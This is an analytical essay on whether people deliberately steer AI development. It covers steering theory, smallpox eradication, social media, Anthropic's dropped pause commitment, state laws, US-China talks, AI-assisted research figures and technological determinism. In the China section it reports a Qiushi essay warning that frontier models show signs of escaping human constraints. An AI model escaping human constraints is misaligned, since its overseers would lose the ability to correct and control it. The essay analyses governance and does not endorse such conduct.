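# Is humanity steering the development of AI? Deliberate choice, long-run trajectories, and the case for slowing or shaping a technology

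## What it means to steer a technology

Steering a technology means acting deliberately to change where its development leads, with the distant effects of the action in view. Nearly every step in the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) is a decision by someone who could give a reason for it. An engineer picks the text a program will learn from, a board approves a data centre, a minister signs an export licence, and an office worker opens a chatbot instead of a search engine. But the economist Robin Hanson has remarked that no one drives the tech train, and it is much harder to name anyone who chose where all these decisions together lead.

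The decisions are easiest to see in the making of a single large model. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, first needs money. It spends much of this on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and the buildings that house them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Staff collect an immense number of examples from across the internet and remove duplicates and some of the harmful or private material. During pre-training, the chips run for weeks or months while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model whenever it makes a mistake. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want, penalise the ones they do not, test the result and repeat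 the process. Researchers meanwhile look for better methods, and their findings change what the money buys. During 2025, the gains came increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and less from making models larger. Finally, the company adds a chat window, filters and tools, and decides on release. It can keep the model for its own staff, sell access through an interface it controls, or publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, which it cannot undo.

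Even developers control only part of how an AI system turns out. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, repeats co-founder Chris Olah's saying that such systems "are grown more than they are built". The developer sets the conditions, as a gardener chooses the plant, the light and the trellis, but nobody designs the inner workings that result.

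### What counts as steering

Most decisions about AI fall short of steering because the people who make them are pursuing nearer-term goals. A product manager who gives a chatbot a memory of past conversations makes a deliberate change, but probably with next quarter's subscriptions in mind. Many such decisions together can change the trajectory of a technology, meaning its speed, direction and endpoint over decades or longer, without anyone having steered it.

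Controlling a particular AI system is also different from steering the development of AI. Even if engineers fully succeeded in making models do what their makers intend, every company would use its model to outdo the others, and that competition might lead to an outcome none of them had chosen.

A lucky outcome can also be mistaken for steering. If the cheapest way to build very capable AI happened to be the safest, companies pursuing profit would reach a good outcome even if nobody aimed for it. People steered toward an outcome only if events would have gone differently had nobody aimed for it. Steering may still end badly. The communist revolutionaries of the twentieth century changed the course of whole countries in pursuit of a distant future society, but the society they got was not the one they had described.

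### Speed and direction

Steering a technology is different from speeding up its progress, though the two are easy to confuse because both look like taking charge of the future. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, distinguishes them in *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* (2021) by comparing the world to a ship. People who want a better life for those aboard can do five different things. Rowing gets the ship sooner to wherever it is already going, which in the world means advancing science, technology and economic growth. Steering means anticipating future states of the world and acting to reach a better one. Anchoring means trying to keep things as they are or were a generation or two ago. Equity means working for fairer relations among the people on board. Mutiny means challenging who runs the ship and on what terms.

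A researcher who halves the cost of training a model is rowing, and so is a government that pays for more data centres without asking what they are for. How much good rowing does depends on where the ship is heading, which the rower may know very little about. Karnofsky accepts this but still thinks the case for rowing is decent, because life has improved for the vast majority of people over the last couple of hundred years, for reasons he does not claim to understand. He is much less sure that the improvement would continue if progress suddenly became far faster.

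He judges steering's track record more harshly. He considers communism an embarrassing example, and otherwise knows of hardly any case in which people foresaw a particular development more than ten or twenty years ahead and intervened successfully. He still favours steering because he thinks a few enormous events, including climate change and advanced AI, are now visible far enough ahead to prepare for. This assumes that foresight has improved, which needs more support than the ship analogy can provide.

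The image of steering a ship also oversimplifies how speed relates to direction. A ship's crew can change speed without changing course, and Amodei draws a similar distinction for AI: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." On this view, the technology's progress is inexorable, but people can still change the order in which they build things, the uses they choose and the details of how they bring AI into society. Yet the same essay recommends restricting chip exports to China, partly to give democracies a lead of a year or two. They could use some of that lead to learn to see inside their models before building truly powerful ones, which would mean going slower than they could. Speed and direction are separate ideas, but changing speed can be a way of changing direction. Slowing down counts as steering when people do it to influence where the technology leads. So does speeding up, though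 most people who speed AI up have simpler reasons.

### What large-scale steering needs

In *The Choice Transition* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas name three conditions for steering a whole civilization. Some person, group or coalition with enough power must see far enough ahead to understand which new forces are emerging and how to shape them. It must care a good deal about long-term consequences. And its members must be able to act together on what they think best. If such a power ever came to predominate, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect the change to last, and they think AI might bring it about.

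Meeting only two of the three conditions is not much use. People who have foresight and care about the distant future can do little to shape it if they cannot act together. People who can act together and see far ahead, but care only about the next election, will use their foresight to win it. None of the conditions requires good intentions, since a dictator could meet all three. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think the world as a whole falls far short on each, though they think it has some foresight, some concern for the distant future and some capacity to cooperate. They offer no measure of how much is enough. The answer probably depends on the target, which is one reason to look at cases.

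The essay describes three kinds of forces that set the course where deliberate choice does not. The first is institutions that people once chose but cannot now easily change, such as legal systems, constitutions, and the profit-seeking corporation. The people who shaped company law were not thinking about AI, but AI companies are subject to it. The second is forces that arise from the interaction of many people and that no one chose. Shoppers who each want cheap meat have, through the market, produced factory farms that many of them find repugnant. Arms races work in a similar way, with each side arming because the other does. The third is natural constraints. Human beings have to eat, other planets are far away, and the laws of nature have so far allowed cheap solar panels but no cost-effective fusion reactor.

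Cotton-Barratt and Douglas admit that the boundaries between these categories are blurry. A corporation, for example, is both an inherited institution and a participant in a competition that no one designed. The categories are still useful because each calls for a different response. A legislature can amend an old law, at least in principle, while an arms race requires an agreement between the competitors, and a law of physics can't be changed.

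### Smallpox: an outcome people aimed at

The eradication of smallpox is one of the best historical examples of successful steering. Edward Jenner created the vaccine in 1796, and for more than a century and a half governments used it as each saw fit. By the 1950s the industrialized countries had eliminated the disease at home, but travellers kept bringing it back. Elsewhere, ministries lost interest when cases fell and regained it when an epidemic came. In *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the official history of the campaign, Fenner, Henderson, Arita and colleagues (1988) estimate that the world still had 10 to 15 million cases in 1967, and probably 1.5 to 2 million deaths. They judge that even a sustained effort by countries and individual donors would have been unlikely to eradicate the disease without a world body to coordinate it. If they are right, smallpox ended because people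 set out to end it, and not simply because countries grew richer.

Health authorities everywhere worried about smallpox because it was severe and could spread anywhere, but acting together was harder than caring about the goal. In 1958 a Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed global eradication to the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO). The Assembly agreed unanimously the next year but then provided almost nothing. Until 1966, Fenner and colleagues report, WHO had at most one medical officer working on smallpox eradication at headquarters and four or five in the field. That year the director general proposed a ten-year plan at $2.4 million a year. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) reports that delegates argued for three days and passed the plan with 60 votes, two more than it needed. The last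 natural case occurred in Somalia on 26 October 1977, less than ten months after the target date.

The planners of smallpox eradication had poor foresight at the start. D. A. Henderson, the American physician who ran the programme, calls the ten-year plan "little more than a theoretical hope". Testing showed that perhaps 80 per cent or more of the vaccine intended for use in 1967 was seriously substandard. In India, house-to-house searches found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had been reporting none. The staff made up for much of their ignorance by tracking one number, the weekly count of new cases, and changing their methods when it did not fall.

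The campaign was also lucky. American backing grew out of a plan to give measles vaccine in West Africa. Henderson thought the plan was a bad one because the countries could never afford to continue it, so he countered with a combined measles and smallpox programme at five times the price. To his surprise, President Johnson accepted it in full. Henderson and Klepac record that Henderson considered it all but certain that any of several obstacles could have stopped the campaign, had unexpected events or special measures not intervened. The result was still not a lucky accident in the sense set out above, because luck would not have led to eradication if people had not already been aiming at zero cases.

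The long-run effects of eradicating smallpox were mostly good. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, calculates that the United States recovers its entire contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate against the disease or treat it. There was also a harmful effect, which scientists had long predicted. *The Rise of Mpox in a Post-Smallpox World* explains that smallpox vaccination had also protected people against mpox, a related virus, and that falling immunity has helped mpox spread. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold stocks of the smallpox virus, according to WHO's *Smallpox* page.

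I think the evidence suggests that the lessons of smallpox eradication don't carry over very far to AI, or even to the rest of public health. By 2013 the world had launched seven global eradication programmes, and smallpox was the only success. The virus had no known animal host, the rash made every case that mattered visible, and one dose of vaccine protected for years. Hardly anyone stood to gain from the spread of smallpox, whereas many people stand to gain from the spread of AI, and they don't agree on what the equivalent of zero cases would be. The campaign also doesn't answer Karnofsky's complaint about foresight, because its leaders set out to remove a harm that people had known for some three thousand years, and they did so in about a decade.

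### Social media: an outcome nobody planned

Social media, by contrast, developed through separate decisions by many people. Facebook began in 2004 as a site for students at one university, and Twitter began two years later as a way to post short updates to friends. Engineers then learnt to rank posts by how likely a user was to respond, because people who responded stayed longer and saw more advertisements. Advertisers moved their money out of newspapers, politicians noticed which kinds of post spread, and parents bought phones for their children because other children had them.

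All of these were deliberate acts. Together they changed how a large part of humanity gets its news, conducts its politics and spends its adolescence. Researchers still dispute how much harm or good this has done, for instance to teenagers' mental health. But whatever the effects, it is hard to find anyone who set out to produce them, as the founders were trying to attract users and the advertisers were looking for customers.

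All three kinds of force contributed to it. American law had shielded websites from most liability for what their users post since 1996, before any of these companies existed. Sites competed for attention, so one that kept its users less engaged than its rivals did was at a disadvantage. And people already cared a great deal about the approval of their peers, which several companies learned to use.

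The companies were powerful and could, within limits, have chosen otherwise. A chief executive could order a change to the ranking of posts and see it take effect for hundreds of millions of people. But those with this control paid very little attention to where the whole development was heading. The health officials of 1966 had an assembly where they could argue for three days and then vote, whereas a government that wanted to know in 2006 where social media was leading would have had no particular person or body to ask.

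## Who decides how AI develops today

A government that wants to know in 2026 where AI is leading can at least call the heads of the companies developing it. On Saturday 28 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and to Demis Hassabis, chair of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. He pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace worried them, and what governments should be doing, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). The last question is an odd one for a prime minister to ask company heads, since governments have the power to make companies stop, which companies don't have over each other.

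At least seven kinds of decision-maker share power over AI, and each can settle only some of the questions. The horizons below are rough judgements of how far ahead each usually has to think.

| Who | What they can decide | Usual horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | What to train, which safeguards to build, when and how to release a model | Months, or a year or two for data centres |
| Investors | How much money developers get, and on what terms | Quarters to several years |
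| US federal government | National law, chip exports, military and public purchasing | Two- and four-year election cycles |
| US states | Duties on developers that do business in the state | A year or two from bill to start date |
| China's government | Law, state investment, export licences, what Chinese firms may release | Five-year plans, with changes in between |
| International meetings | Shared principles, standards, channels for talking | About a year, until the next host takes over |
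| The public | Votes, purchases, protest | The next election, or the next purchase |

Developers make the decisions that matter most from month to month, and they revise them quickly. Google released four variants of its Gemini 4 model between 13 October and 18 November 2026. Investors decide how much a developer can spend. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first public share offering, on 19 November, raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Shareholders who dislike a company's direction can sell, but selling has less effect on what the company builds than on who owns it.

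The US federal government probably has the widest reach of any single body on the list, because most of the leading developers are American and Congress could bind them all. Anthropic (2026) complained in February that federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that talk of safety had yet to gain much influence. Anthropic is an interested party, but state legislatures have certainly acted sooner than the federal government.

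### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules, in September 2023. If a model crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, the company had to bring in stricter safeguards. If it couldn't do so in time, it had to pause training more powerful models until its safety procedures caught up, according to the original text quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic's leaders hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that a model crossing one of the thresholds would prompt governments to act.

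Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Under its rules, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not unconditionally commit the company to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. The stated reason is a coordination problem, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but most of them dislike the joint result. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

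The company gave other reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Stronger models had arrived before longer laboratory trials finished. Some of the safeguards it had imagined for later models were probably more than any single company could achieve. The research organisation RAND describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

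Part of Anthropic's old promise remains. The company still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one and it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also commits to delaying if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it can't. In an April revision, Anthropic (2026) added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is. Neither commitment covers a close race against a less careful rival, when a pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

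The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now give no weight to any developer's promises. The company's argument has some force, because a pause that mainly hands the lead to someone less careful could leave the world worse off. But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment because of a forecast. It had a commercial interest in believing that forecast, as any developer would.

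Anthropic comes close to meeting two of the three conditions for steering. It sees further ahead than most, because it knows what its unreleased models can do, and it says at length that it cares about the long term. It lacks the third, the ability to act together with its competitors. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Since the heads of two leading developers agree on this, the obstacle is probably real, though neither company has tested it by stopping.

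Public criticism peaked on 18 November, the day before the share offering, with *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter led by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. The letter accuses Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds its own better successors, while it "races to build it first". It also accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze.

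The signatories want very different things. Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster technological progress under the name Beff Jezos, signed the same text as Nate Soares, whose institute wants to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Though they could agree on what was wrong with one company, they could hardly have settled on what it should do next. The offering went ahead the following morning and set a record for size.

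### State laws

Three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* by the trade news site The Paypers (2026). That maximum is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and added annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

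*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces much of the Californian and New York laws, and parts of the European Union's AI Act, to frameworks that developers had first written for themselves. Legislators then made this voluntary practice mandatory. Anthropic had hoped its original policy would lead to such laws, and this is one of the policy's better results, although the company has since withdrawn the strictest part of its framework.

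The legislators deliberately addressed catastrophic risks, so they were steering AI development, though modestly. Their laws mostly make it easier to foresee risks. From 2027, officials in several states should learn about incidents within days or weeks, and from 2028, outside auditors will examine large developers every year. The laws don't limit how fast developers move or which systems they build. The three states acted separately, but a developer that wants customers in all of them will probably design its procedures around the strictest rule.

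### China, and its talks with the United States

China's government can bind its own AI developers more quickly than Washington usually binds American ones. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an explosion in machine intelligence could threaten human survival. The essay isn't binding, but officials read the journal to learn what the leadership thinks.

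The other move came on 16 October, when China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts anything developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers, and it doesn't apply to foreigners who use Chinese models through a website or an app. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims and said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Like the American limits on chip sales, these controls mainly affect who has the technology and have much less influence on how it develops.

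China may come nearest to meeting all three conditions within its own borders. It habitually plans for the long term, its officials now write about extreme risks, and it can make companies comply. But it can't bind companies in California, and a Chinese leader who slowed only Chinese developers would face the same objection Anthropic raised against pausing alone.

Together, the United States and China could bind nearly every frontier developer, so their talks matter more than the modest results suggest. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he didn't describe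 any. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control".

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The incident channel is probably the firmest result so far, because both sides can use it without agreeing on anything else. Beyond that, the two most powerful governments have said they share a concern but have not yet written down what either will do about it.

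### The Manchester Compact

Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI might be approaching a tipping point at which it improves itself with little or no human direction. He said its future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a Manchester Compact with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should be used for good ends such as medicine and kept from bad actors.

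He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will put international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight.

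The plan is unusually well informed. In a letter dated 29 November, the institute's directors told Burnham that nobody knows how to make a model consistently do what its developers intend, and that they had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems (quoted in Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). So Burnham has some foresight and a declared concern for the long term, but little power over the companies. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on Politico's reporting, lists the obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable.

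G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and Burnham's four guardrails are broad enough that a government could sign all of them and change nothing. A unanimous vote similarly did little for the smallpox campaign until money followed. The guardrails would be much stronger with specific time limits, such as a deadline for incident reports or a date for the first inspections.

### Is self-improvement a choice?

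It is hardest to say who decided what at the tipping point that worries Burnham. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that Google found no significant acceleration of Google DeepMind's own research by AI. Google published the finding in October 2026 in the safety report for its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. An internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, and Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

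About six weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. He did not claim that the process runs on its own, and said humans would keep overseeing it (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*).

The two accounts can both be true. Three of the four Gemini 4 variants came out after Argon, so the help from AI may have grown in between. A laboratory can also rely heavily on AI without its measured progress getting faster, if each new gain is harder to find than the last. But an interview is less rigorous evidence than a safety report, and "a major factor" is a vague claim. The October report is the better evidence of what had happened by October, but neither source establishes how fast progress is now.

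The other large developers report a steeper change. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, summarises the figures in the AI Security Institute's letter. OpenAI's researchers each direct nearly six working days of AI labour for every day they work, up from half a day at the start of the year. At Anthropic, AI leads 26 per cent of research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The evaluation group METR estimates from internal data that models are improving about twice as fast as before.

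If METR is right, the industry is close to a threshold that Anthropic set for itself. Anthropic's policy calls for much stronger safeguards once a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. However, METR's baseline may differ from Anthropic's, and outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping its competitors.

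Full automation of AI R&D still looks some way off, judging by the one public test of whether AI can invent new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and the best of them achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain.

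In one sense, people are plainly choosing self-improvement. Owen and Bye note that leading companies say they are building automated AI researchers, and that several of them call self-improving AI potentially very dangerous. But researchers hand over the work itself in small pieces, such as a task given to an agent in the morning because it will be done by the afternoon. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, while the share of work they delegate keeps growing. The move from 1 per cent to 26 per cent at Anthropic took thousands of such decisions, and each would have made sense to the person who made it even if the company had never announced a goal.

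The direction of AI development therefore looks chosen, but its pace much less so. A company could choose its pace by stating in advance what share of its research it won't hand over to AI, and keeping to that limit even when a rival exceeds it. Anthropic's threshold is a partial attempt at this, but crossing it triggers more safeguards and reporting and doesn't generally require the company to stop.

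### What the public wants

Polls suggest that most people would prefer slower, more cautious AI development. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slows AI development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed.

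Surveys about superintelligence have found similar views. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64 per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until they have proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. In January 2025, YouGov asked 2,344 British adults about laws on AI. Eighty-seven per cent backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

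These results need some discounting. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against a race to superintelligence, and its 64 per cent combines people who would wait with people who would never go ahead. Control AI, which campaigns for stricter rules, commissioned the British poll. Gallup's question is more balanced, but "safety" is easy to favour when delay is the only stated drawback. All three polls also predate the events of 2026. Still, the margins are so large that better wording would probably shrink the majorities without reversing them.

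Current AI development looks more like the minority's choice. None of the three state laws requires a developer to prove that a system is safe before releasing it, and the largest share offering on record has just raised money for faster development. The most likely explanation is that answering a poll requires nothing further of people and binds nobody. The same person can tell Gallup that AI should slow down, use a chatbot at work, hold a pension fund that buys Anthropic's shares, and vote based on housing prices.

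### Dispersed steering, or none

One fair reading is that people are steering AI, in many places and over short periods. Legislators in three states wrote rules for a risk that had not yet materialised. A government institute tests models and reports its findings to a prime minister. Two rival powers have set up a channel for reporting accidents. Anthropic's first policy, whatever became of it, led other companies to write their own, and legislators incorporated those policies into law. Events would probably have gone differently if nobody had been aiming at safety, which was the test for steering. On this reading, nobody needs to choose the destination today, because corrections every year or two can keep a technology on an acceptable course, much as they did with cars and medicines.

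The other reading emphasizes what prompted each decision. Anthropic changed its policy because of what its rivals might do. The states largely wrote down what companies were already doing, and Burnham spoke up after the laboratories' own figures alarmed his advisers. Beijing and Washington are watching each other. All of these actors have reasons, some of them admirable, but the decisions that set the pace belong to developers who say they can't slow down alone. None of these actors has both the power and the agreement needed to choose where AI ends up.

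Supporters of the two readings can accept every fact above and still disagree about whether corrections will come early enough to work, before what they are meant to correct becomes too hard to change. The first compulsory audits in Illinois begin in 2028, while at Anthropic the share of research that AI leads rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in less than ten months.

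## Whether technology follows a fixed path

Anyone who hopes to correct the course of AI every year or two assumes that people can change it. Technological determinists doubt this, because they think technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend an unusually strong version of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water's arrival at the valley floor.

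Technological determinism is made up of five claims, and a person can accept some and reject the rest. The telephone illustrates how the claims differ.

| Claim | Applied to the telephone | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention at all | Someone would have built one sooner or later | Separate inventors or societies reaching the same thing |
| Timing | Someone would have built one by about 1880 | Short gaps between an invention becoming possible and appearing |
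| Order | It had to come after the telegraph | Links between inventions that nobody could have bypassed |
| Form | It would have worked much as Alexander Graham Bell's did | Unconnected inventors arriving at the same design |
| Use | Households would have used it to talk to each other | Different societies putting the same device to the same purpose |

Some of these claims imply others. If every invention had a fixed date, the order would be fixed too, and each invention would be certain to appear. But a technology that is certain to arrive could arrive in 2030 or in 2300, and one that arrives on schedule can still go largely unused. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed much less in China than in Europe, partly because a Chinese printer needed thousands of characters.

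### The argument for a future already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They start from the idea of a tech tree, in which each invention depends on certain earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope, for example, before learning to grind lenses. In their view, people discover this tree and cannot choose its shape. Their main evidence is that inventors working separately often invent the same thing at almost the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain that April. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and for Elisha Gray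 filed papers for almost identical telephones at the same patent office.

The essay then compares the Aztecs and the Spanish, whose societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519. Both had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, much as vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina.

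Barnett and colleagues add that governments fail to hold back a technology that has no substitute. Nuclear power was easy to restrict because people could burn coal or gas instead, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and several countries built them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. The American campaign against strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. Human cloning, an apparent exception, would in their view take decades to give anyone an advantage.

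The last step of the argument applies this reasoning to AI. A machine can in principle do any task, so a country that refuses AI will fall far behind. People also can't settle for AI that only assists workers, because machines that replace workers will outcompete machines that help them. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. The argument concludes that the only choice left is whether to build machines that replace workers now or let someone else do it.

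The essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. Its conclusion is convenient for a company whose recruits may have doubts about the work, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

### How much simultaneous discovery proves

The sociologist Robert K. Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, thought that independent multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Even if he was right, it wouldn't follow that every possible invention gets made, because a list of inventions that two people made independently leaves out the ones that nobody made.

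Simple probability shows how large that gap could be. Let *m* be the average number of people who would independently succeed at a possible invention within, say, 20 years. If chance alone determines who invents what, the share of possible inventions that nobody makes is *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>, and the share that exactly one person makes is *m* times that. With *m* at 1.3, about 27 per cent go unmade, 35 per cent have one inventor and 37 per cent have two or more. Multiple discovery would then be more common than single discovery, as Merton held, even though more than a quarter of possible inventions had not been made. For the unmade share to fall to 1 per cent, *m* would have to be about 4.6, and only one invention in twenty would then have a single inventor.

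In practice, inventors crowd around obvious ideas and leave obscure ones alone, so the missed share is probably higher than these figures. But rivals often give up when they hear that someone has succeeded, so many discoveries that would have been made more than once are recorded only once. Even allowing for both effects, the fact that inventions are often made twice does not show that they were bound to appear.

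The famous pairs of inventors also had much in common. Hall and Héroult, for example, learned the same chemistry, had access to electric current and could sell to the same kind of industrial economy. Their coincidence is good evidence that, under those conditions, someone would have found a practical way to produce aluminium at about that time and in about that way. It doesn't show what a society with different sciences or different wants would have done.

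For AI, the claim about timing has a more specific basis. Barnett and colleagues estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Allan Dafoe, then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued similarly on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that researchers had the basic ideas behind neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody would soon have made the breakthroughs. In his view, they could not have come much earlier and were unlikely to come much later.

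In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, draws the opposite lesson from the same years. He points out that Google published the design behind today's language models when secrecy would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return, and it released ChatGPT even though most people there did not expect it to succeed. Drago concludes that such choices brought general AI decades closer.

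A shift of "decades" is hard to believe if Dafoe is right about cheap computing. But the supply of computing depended partly on those choices, because companies ordered AI chips in enormous numbers only after they saw from ChatGPT that there was a market. A fair guess seems to be a shift of several years in either direction, which is a long time for a legislature even if it matters little to a theory of history.

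### What the tech tree fixes about order

According to Étienne Fortier-Dubois, the idea of a tech tree comes from the 1980 board game *Civilization*, and Sid Meier's 1991 computer game made it popular. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes his project to build a tech tree of real inventions, which puts every major invention on a timeline with the connections between them, including an unexpected one between the revolver and the movie camera. A map like this can show which inventions influenced others, but because there is only one history to draw it from, it can't show that the camera needed the revolver.

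Even where the dependence is real, it fixes the order only along a single branch of the technology tree. If ten inventions all need electricity but none needs any of the others, they could arrive in more than 3.6 million orders. In computer security, for example, Drago sees no reason in principle why tools for attack must come before tools for defence. Profit often determines which of the possible orders occurs, as Barnett and colleagues could answer, but what is profitable depends on what people will pay for, and governments change that all the time with taxes, subsidies and purchases.

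### Societies that developed apart

The wheel is Drago's best counterexample. Barnett and colleagues list it among the things that distant civilizations invented independently. The peoples of Mesoamerica did invent it in a sense, since they put wheels on children's toys, but they built no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya had raised, paved roads, one of which ran almost straight for more than sixty miles, but no wheeled traffic. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry packs rather than pull carts.

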